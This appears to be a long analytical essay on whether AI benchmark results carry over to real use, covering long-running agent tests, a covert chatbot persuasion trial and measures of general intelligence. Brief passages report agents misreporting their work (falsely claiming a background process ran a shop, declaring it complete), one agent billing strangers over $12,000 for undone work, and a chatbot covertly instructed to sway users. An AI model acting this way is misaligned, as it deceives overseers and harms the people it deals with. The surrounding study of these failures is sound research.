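Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. The higher-scoring system leaves four times as many defects after review as the lower-scoring one, because most of its mistakes are omitted cases, while the lower-scoring system mostly invents citations that any reviewer can spot. An analyst who applied the 90% average to both systems would expect the higher-scoring one to leave a quarter as many defects as the other, and the firm would buy the wrong product.

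A critic could reply that "defective draft" was too crude a category, and that a study that separated omissions from inventions would have shown the difference. Reynolds agrees that the finer category would fix the prediction. But someone has to know enough about legal work to suspect that the distinction matters. Even then, the analyst can correct the prediction from existing data only if the original researchers recorded the type of each defect. If they reported only totals, someone has to collect the data again.

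### Composition, convergence and replacement

Reynolds distinguishes three ways studies can relate to one another. In composition, the conclusion of one study becomes a premise of the next. A law firm could test several systems on its own requests, find that benchmark scores predict how many drafts are defective, and then measure how many defects review removes from each system's drafts. Together, the results could be used to estimate defects in finished memos from benchmark scores, provided that the conditions matched and the analyst allowed for differences like those in the table.

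Evidence converges when separate studies support the same claim and none depends on another's result. A benchmark, an expert's assessment and an experiment on how a model processes its input could all suggest that the model reasons well. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the studies share questions, scoring methods or closely related models. Twenty answers from one model, for instance, are evidence about only that model.

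Convergent results may also support a narrower claim than people want to make. Reynolds cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The models' sexism scores correlated with their racism scores (0.47), as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. This correlation is evidence about what the questionnaires measure, but not about how the models will treat users.

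In replacement, direct evidence from real use makes the longer argument unnecessary. The Ontario law firm can sample its own reviewed memos and count the defects without establishing whether the model is good at legal reasoning. This is often better because it requires fewer assumptions. But a good result wouldn't confirm that the benchmark predicts real work, because the firm would have tested only one application. That application's benchmark score is the same for every request, so it can't explain why some memos fail.

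OpenAI's internal success rates are also replacement evidence. They describe delegated research directly and do not depend on METR's tests. Comparing the five fields shows how much these rates differ from METR's time horizons.

| Field | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model in METR's chosen scaffold | The agents that OpenAI's researchers use |
| Population of cases | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software | Whatever researchers choose to delegate |
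| Conditions | Instructions that a newcomer could follow | Everyday requests within OpenAI's own systems |
| Outcome | Mostly automatic scores | Success without human help, as OpenAI's classifier judges it |
| Period | The date of each model's test | March and October 2026 |

Calling METR's chart "wrong" is too strong. Every field differs, so Naam's ratios do not show that METR measured its own tasks badly. They do show that using the chart to predict work inside an AI company requires evidence connecting the two. A company could gather that evidence by running several models on one fixed sample of its researchers' requests and checking whether the models with longer horizons succeed more often, and by how much.

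### Whether the principle is new

Validity researchers could object that Reynolds has only restated Kane, who warned that one weak link can ruin an argument. That warning also covers the connections between the argument's steps, so an evaluator who followed Kane fully would have to defend the assumptions behind them, including that reviewers catch every system's mistakes equally well.

Reynolds accepts this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory. He answers that the warning about weak links applies only once the steps form a chain, and evidence about AI systems often doesn't form one. For example, a developer publishes a benchmark score, academics test a related product, a law firm studies its reviewers, and someone else later combines the results. In the procedure Reynolds offers for such cases, the evaluator records the five fields at both ends of each step, checks whether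 the end of each step matches the start of the next, and only then asks whether the evidence carries across.

The theoretical objection is fair, but the procedure is still useful. A buyer with no training in statistics can see that a benchmark that supplies the legal texts did not test a product's ability to search for them. Hidden differences, such as the one between omitted and invented cases, are much harder to find, and a buyer who doesn't know the work will not find them by filling in five fields.

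The procedure needs information from both the developer and the firm. The developer can test the model but cannot observe the firm's requests or reviewers, and the firm usually cannot see how the model did on each benchmark question. If the developer publishes only an average score, the firm cannot tell whether the model's mistakes are the kind its lawyers catch.

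## How long the evidence stays valid

A law firm that checks a sample of its memos in January learns how well its process worked that month. By June, its agents may have been running unattended for months, its lawyers may have grown used to trusting the drafts, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Any of these changes can make a sound January result misleading.

### Agents left running

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on running a simulated online clothing shop. The shop opens with 18 months of past orders, and customers keep ordering whether or not the model is ready. The model has 29 tools for jobs such as setting prices, restocking and paying refunds. The number of actions is limited per period of simulated time, so a model is not penalized for being slow. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how much the shop's net assets grow compared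 with the growth that simple scripted programs achieve.

Each model made 99 attempts at scenarios lasting 30 to 45 simulated days, and nine attempts at a full year.

| Model | Average score, 30 to 45 days | Average score, full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
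| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |

The short-run order of the models partly carries over to the year. The same four models rank highest in both columns, and the rank correlation between the columns is 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Raghuvanshi and colleagues' conclusion that the order does not carry over is therefore too strong.

In four of its nine attempts at the full year, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the shop, then waited instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the shop complete on day 185 and stopped. There was no sign of either failure in the 693 short runs, where all seven models had perfect attendance scores.

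However, running time may not be the cause. The two tests used different harnesses and levels of reasoning effort, and the full-year test had no scripted shocks, such as a supplier failing. Gemini also used a scheduling tool in the harness to wait. Repeating the short scenarios in the full-year harness would help separate these explanations.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues suspect that this harness, Claude Code, also helped raise the scores. But in *CEO-Bench* (2026), which simulates a company, Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in a minimal harness. The simulation was also hard for reasons besides its length, since every model still ended with less cash than it started with when the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its full length.

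*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts to agents that had to decide for themselves when to act. One agent, built on Claude Haiku, had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for the first week, so a one-week test would have found nothing wrong, but it then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the rest on the last day.

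Other failures start on the first day. Agents that had to predict which Reddit posts would become popular often set a sleep interval at the start and kept to it. In one run, an agent using a Qwen model woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs in which the agent woke every six hours. Testers can catch this kind of failure early. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted each day's work from whichever had done best so far, and dropped weak ones on days 2 and 7. This raised the average score on the Reddit task for both models they tried, under all three scheduling methods.

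Because such habits can last for a whole run, a month of daily tasks may be closer to one observation than to thirty. Among the strongest models in ReLiveGym, repeated runs of the same set-up differed so much that they explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or harness did. Long runs therefore need repeating, although they are expensive. If a model abandons its shop in one run out of nine, the chance of seeing this at least once in three runs is only

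1 − (8/9)³ ≈ 30%

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances, to see whether performance declines within a run. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. This drop doesn't establish Mittal's conclusion that the risk of failure rises during a run, because an agent that gets a balance wrong at step 5 will usually still have it wrong at step 20. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the risk of a first mistake were the same at every step. To show that the risk rises, Mittal would have to measure how often first mistakes occur at each step, counting only the runs that had been correct until then.

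### Real businesses and real clocks

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona was built on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) assessed the café after two weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about four weeks the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hopes set-up costs explain the loss, but four weeks is too short to tell.

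One of Mona's faults could appear only with time. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of it. A test short enough to fit inside the window cannot reveal this problem. Similarly, in Mittal's experiments, success fell faster with the number of steps when models could see less of their own history. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar lapse by Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written.

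Tests in real time are usually much shorter, and a short period can change what a measure means. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked above both. Advertising costs money immediately but may take weeks to bring in customers, so ranking agents by profit after 77 hours favors those that don't try to win customers.

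Models look more capable in tests that simulate a year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make money. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. This is compatible with the results for the online businesses, because those businesses had to find a product and customers within days, whereas the vending business starts with a machine and has a year to recover its costs.

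The length of a run is also a poor measure of how much an agent did. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them slept most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break, and none earned any revenue. Yet three days were long enough to reveal serious misconduct. One agent billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

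*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a longer, more successful run, in which an agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The agent referred problems to a person about two dozen times, so any description of the configuration should include that person. The model's weights stayed the same, but notes the agent wrote early in the run changed what it did later, so a test on the first day would not have covered the agent as it was on the tenth.

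Researchers can also change a configuration in the middle of a run. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents that chatted on Discord became much more likely over time to start conversations. But the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions during the run, and they acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the rewriting from changes that emerged on their own.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

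A long trial with people can give a very different answer from a single session. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks.

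One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions allowed this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

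| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval, in percentage points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Someone who knew only the result of the open conversation might have overestimated what eight weeks of persuasion would do, because the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss.

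Correcting for these missed opportunities still gives the wrong answer. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

which is more than five times the measured effect. The covert arguments were also much weaker. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

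Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some covert arguments came weeks before the final survey. In a side experiment, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect after three weeks.

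The covert result is just as poor a guide to the open one. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each person reached, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose usual conversations gave the chatbot the most chances to argue received 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no sign that they changed their minds more.

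The small effect depends on how people used chatbots in 2026. If people discuss politics with chatbots more often, covert persuasion could have a larger effect even if the chatbots argue no better. Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade, although users might notice. Even in this trial, the covert group was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

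Long use may also affect how carefully people check a system's work. During the first four weeks, before any covert persuasion, average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but trust is not the same as reliance. To measure reliance, the law firm could plant errors in drafts in the first and sixth months and compare how many its lawyers catch. To measure loss of skill, it would have to test its lawyers without the system and compare them with similar lawyers who had never used it, because someone who has forgotten how to do the research can still produce a good memo with the system.

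### What changes after a test

Reynolds compares the problem of extending a test result to new cases with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue.

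Similarly, the law firm's memos are equally consistent with the claim that the product writes sound memos and the claim that it does so only until the next update. Checking more memos from the same months cannot show which claim is true. The second claim deserves to be taken seriously because software vendors do replace their models, whereas nobody has a reason to expect emeralds to change colour on a particular date.

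A product can keep its name when its model changes. In 2023, GPT-4 began formatting its code differently, which would have broken a customer's software if it relied on the old format, even if the model could code as well as before.

A newer model can also do worse at the task itself. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 on Vending-Bench, 17% less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182. Each average comes from six runs, so chance could explain some or all of the difference. Even so, a customer who had tested Opus 5 could not assume that Opus 5.5 would do at least as well.

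The tools change as well. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tool servers that change, because benchmarks with fixed tools cannot show whether an agent copes with such changes. It also studies how real tool servers change, both during use and between published versions.

Finally, users and their requests change. Lawyers who learn to write better requests may get better drafts from the same model. If they then trust it with harder questions, the share of sound memos could fall even though neither the model nor the lawyers have become worse at the work.

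### Why "cannot" expires before "can"

Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has an ability. Further testing of an unchanged model can therefore raise but not lower the best known result, unless an earlier success turns out to be false. A claim that the model lacks an ability holds only until someone finds conditions under which the model reliably succeeds.

In ReLiveGym, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models in the study, did poorly on a routine price-checking task with two of the three methods of scheduling its work. It scored 100% with the third, which let it write a small program to check prices and send the notifications. A tester who had tried only the first two methods might have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

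Further training can overturn a negative result too. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on five short shop scenarios that were not part of the test. The model made a profit in 3% of test runs before training and 72% afterwards, though the trained model still reached the benchmark's pass mark in only three of 99 runs. The test conditions also partly caused the original failure, since the untrained model used up its limit of 150 turns in 97 of 99 runs.

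Harding and Sharadin would count the trained network as a new model, so the old claim of inability could still be strictly true. That offers little reassurance to a developer who has released a model's weights, because anyone with the skill and computing power can make the new version. The claim "AI cannot do this" is even easier to disprove, because a new model can make it false as easily as a new harness can. New models and new harnesses both contributed to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September.

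The argument is weaker for a service that its provider keeps updating. Suppose an update makes the law firm's memos worse. It is still true that January's configuration could write sound memos, but that doesn't help the firm if the provider has withdrawn that version. The firm needed a claim about the service it would receive in June, and after the update that claim no longer holds. An update could even reverse the usual order, if the service can no longer do a task it once did but still fails at another task it failed before.

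An agent can also stop working even if its model has not changed. For example, an agent that files documents through a court's website could fail if the site is redesigned. A finding that a system can do a task stays valid longer than a finding that it cannot, provided the claim is that a preserved model succeeds under some preserved set of conditions. This does not apply to a claim that a service reliably does a job for its current customers, because that claim depends on conditions the customers do not control.

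### Later data, version records and retests

One remedy is to test on events that happened after the model's training. Jin and colleagues used only data from after 1 March 2026, later than the known knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested. They also released the software that prepares the data, so others can build newer versions of the tasks. But the news may be harder to predict in some months than in others. If a new model scores lower on June's news than an old one did on March's, the tester should run the old model on June's news before concluding that the new model is worse.

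That requires a record of the old configuration. For every StoreBench run, Raghuvanshi and colleagues record the software version and digital fingerprints of the starting data and the scoring file. Anyone with the full environment can replay an agent's actions and get exactly the same accounts. This makes the score reproducible, but nobody can rerun the original model if its provider has changed or withdrawn it. A tester should therefore also record the model's exact version, its settings and the date, and keep a copy of the model where the licence allows it.

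A tester can also decide in advance which events will require a new test. For the law firm, these should include any change to the product, a new kind of request and a change in how lawyers review the drafts. A claim that a model can't do something also needs retesting when a better harness becomes available or a new prompting method works on a similar model, because either could make the task possible without any change to the model.

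Some changes happen without an announcement, so the firm also has to keep sampling memos. Suppose an update raises the share of defective memos from 2% to 6%. The table shows two monthly checks that could detect this increase, each with about a 2% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Memos checked each month | Defects that trigger a full retest | Chance of noticing the rise within a month |
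|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 or more | 35% |
| 200 | 9 or more | 85% |

With the smaller check, the firm would probably send out a month of worse memos before it noticed. It could reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to announce every change and checking many more memos in the weeks after each one.

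## What calling a system general or specialised tells us

A law firm that keeps sampling its memos learns how well one product handles two kinds of request, but very little about whether the same model could plan a conference or interpret an X-ray. People who call a system "general" usually expect it to do well at tasks nobody has tried with it, and people who call it "specialised" expect it to fail at them. The evidence needed to support either expectation depends on what the word means, and researchers and lawmakers have used it in very different ways.

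### What would count as general

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. Nobody can calculate K exactly, but a tester could approximate the score by drawing many environments at random, favouring simple ones, and recording how the same unchanged agent does in each.

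The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that, with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. If a program needs a million games to play as well as a person does after a week, the person is more intelligent by this definition. The evidence for such intelligence is quick learning on unfamiliar tasks, which is why ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series Chollet began, counts a player's actions.

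Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by both breadth and level of performance, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but mediocre. To reach the "Competent" level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system must at least match the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, so a tester needs results from skilled adults on the same tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of their time one level lower, at "Emerging".

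Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test a system on the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Freiesleben also uses, and average the results into a score from 0% to 100%. This average can hide a serious gap. With ten equally weighted abilities, a system that scored 100% on nine but could store no long-term memories would get 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area and compares averages that penalise a weak ability to different degrees, including the geometric mean, which would give the same system 0%.

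The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded the threshold. A regulator can check most of this from the developer's training records, without testing the model.

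One system can be general under some of these definitions and not under others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance, failed under definitions like those of Chollet, Morris and Hendrycks, and could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may differ for newer systems. Even with better systems, people will still have to decide whether breadth, learning speed or economic value is the right thing to measure.

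"Specialised" is just as ambiguous. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human go players, was specialised because it could only play go. A bank's chatbot may refuse every subject except banking although the model underneath can also write poetry and debug software, so "specialised" describes only the product.

### One number for many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested that the tests all draw on a general intelligence, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. If models show the same pattern, their results on a few tests are evidence of how they would do on others, which is what a user hopes to learn when a system is called general.

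AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on different benchmarks. Pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as pairs from the same category. Krakauer found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a figure of about 66% in a study of 591 models. The figure for people is typically 40% to 60%.

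The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used in his comparison with real research work, condenses this pattern into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability (the index itself), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch estimates all three together from benchmark scores alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The table compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

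| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch's index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B were tested on a mathematics benchmark, and B and C on a coding benchmark, the index can use B's results to compare A with C. The units are arbitrary because Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

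The index would be of little use for judging untried tasks if it only summarised old scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) checked whether an early version could predict METR's time horizons. They estimated the relation from about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, against 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining tests captures something that a typical single test misses. The test would be harder to repeat with the current index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's tasks.

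Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, and their prediction errors show where it falls short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore offers separate indices for fields such as mathematics. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall index of 160. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

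### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models that do well at some tasks also do well at others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep explanation gives a reason to expect success at tasks that no developer has trained for.

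Progress over time can produce a strong correlation without any shared ability. Suppose that average scores in law and mathematics both rise from 30% to 50% to 70% over three years because developers work on both. Among models from the same year, scores on each test typically vary by 10 points around the average, and a model's law score is unrelated to its mathematics score. Pooling equal numbers of models from each year still gives a correlation of about 0.73, which happens to equal Epoch's median. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly.

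Krakauer partly avoids this problem by analysing each period separately. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, so a trend over several years cannot be the whole explanation. But models from one year differ in size and budget, and they learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Unlike people who take intelligence tests, models are also built partly to score well on well-known benchmarks.

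The share then fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise. But that figure comes from only four models, so the largest component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the abilities are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

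Epoch found a weaker, statistically borderline second component in its data, which reflected relative strength on long tasks with tools and relative weakness on vision and some advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and mathematics had not improved to match. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later, so the weakness did not last, but this does not show whether it disappeared through separate training or as a side effect of other improvements. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies differ on whether there are one, two or three factors largely because they used different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

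*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, criticises how tests are chosen. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd, arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability likewise contain what their designers happened to collect. No one could draw a fair sample of all cognitive tasks, because no complete list of them exists.

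One defence of general tests is that a test can predict a great deal without containing everything. Intelligence tests use a few kinds of puzzle, and their scores predict educational attainment and job performance. But psychologists established this by comparing the scores with what people achieved at school and at work. There is little equivalent evidence for AI, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggests that the index is a poor guide to the level of performance there.

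### A scale without equal units

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does.

The spacing of the index comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes. On that curve, with a slope of 1, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. With a straight line, the second step would be only 1.65 times as large as the first. Lewis points out that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits Epoch's data about as well, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

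Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice, since the broad trend looks similar with either curve. A bigger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch's index rose faster from about mid-2024, when reasoning models arrived. Benchmark designers also began publishing many more tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suit those models and separate them more sharply. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. The new tests might therefore explain part of the apparent acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because real progress could produce the same data.

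The choice of unit can also make the same progress look steady or accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that adding a fixed amount to their capability score multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so a straight line in the score becomes an exponential curve in the time horizon. Lewis shows that treating the horizon as capability itself has an odd implication. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

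People can still rank models. A customer choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better, and Lewis agrees that higher scores usually indicate this. But claiming that AI is improving twice as fast as before requires a scale with equal units. Lewis recommends replacing broad questions with specific ones wherever possible, for example by asking about security incidents and insurance premiums instead of "capability" in hacking.

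### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models have human-level general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

Their argument is most persuasive where they call for judging people and models by the same standard. We credit strangers with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. No person masters every subject, and people have false memories, so gaps and invented facts shouldn't disqualify a model either. Johnson, who explains the comment for the university, says the four scholars also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence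 doesn't require physical skill.

The four academics then look for increasingly demanding evidence, first in ordinary conversation and then in expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They conclude that the leading models meet both standards. A third standard, revolutionary scientific discovery, is more than we ask of people. The evidence has become stronger since February, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is such a discovery, although a mathematician helped to find it.

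Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that the comparison is unequal. On this view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we know that language models predict text, and this is enough to explain their behaviour. But a complete account of a person's neurons would also explain their behaviour, and few people would conclude from it that the person had no intelligence. We also can't tell which problems a model will solve just from knowing that it predicts text.

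An AI system that succeeds at advanced mathematics may still lack basic abilities that we would expect in a person who did the same. When a person wins a mathematics medal, we can safely assume that they can also follow a story or notice that a meeting has moved. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers rely on such shared abilities without testing them, and that nobody can assume them in an AI system. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about olympiad problems, because expert mathematical reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. Models that help to prove famous conjectures still design evaluations that METR's staff do not find useful.

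The comment could be right that models deserve to be called general as much as people do, but we could still predict less from that label about a model than about a person. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and doubts that the question is a good one. An employer has reason to agree, because the answer does not determine which jobs to give the model.

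### Profiles instead of a label

Prunty and colleagues propose describing a system by its level on several capabilities, much as we might describe a high jumper by the height she can clear. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height. We can predict very little from the fact that she cleared 85% of her jumps unless we also know where the bar was.

The researchers started with 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability a question requires. Two language models used these scales to rate 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight, because hard questions tend to require many capabilities at once. A statistical model then estimated each system's level of each capability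 from the questions it got right and wrong.

For each capability that a question requires, the statistical model subtracts the demand from the system's level to get a margin, *m*. It combines the margins as

*z* = *a* − log(average of e^(−*m*))

where *a* is a baseline shared by all systems, and converts *z* into a probability of success with an S-shaped curve. This rule gives the most weight to the weakest capability. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, and take the baseline as zero. A plain average of the margins would give a 73% chance of success, but this rule gives 42%.

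The researchers profiled six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. The table gives averages across the six.

| Capability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
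| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Accuracy hardly varies across most of the table, while the estimated levels vary widely. The profile may reveal weaknesses that are not visible in the averages, since a question about facts can also need planning. But this depends heavily on the statistical model being right, and the three lowest capabilities are also the ones that were hardest to separate from others. In a test on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered their relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated profiles. However, the researchers had simulated the answers with the same equations, so the test could not show whether those equations fit real questions.

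A system's answers alone show what it is relatively good at, but a claim about its overall level of ability also requires assuming that all systems share a baseline. This is because raising all of a system's capabilities and lowering its baseline by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. In the simulations, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 when each system had its own baseline and 0.98 when all systems shared one.

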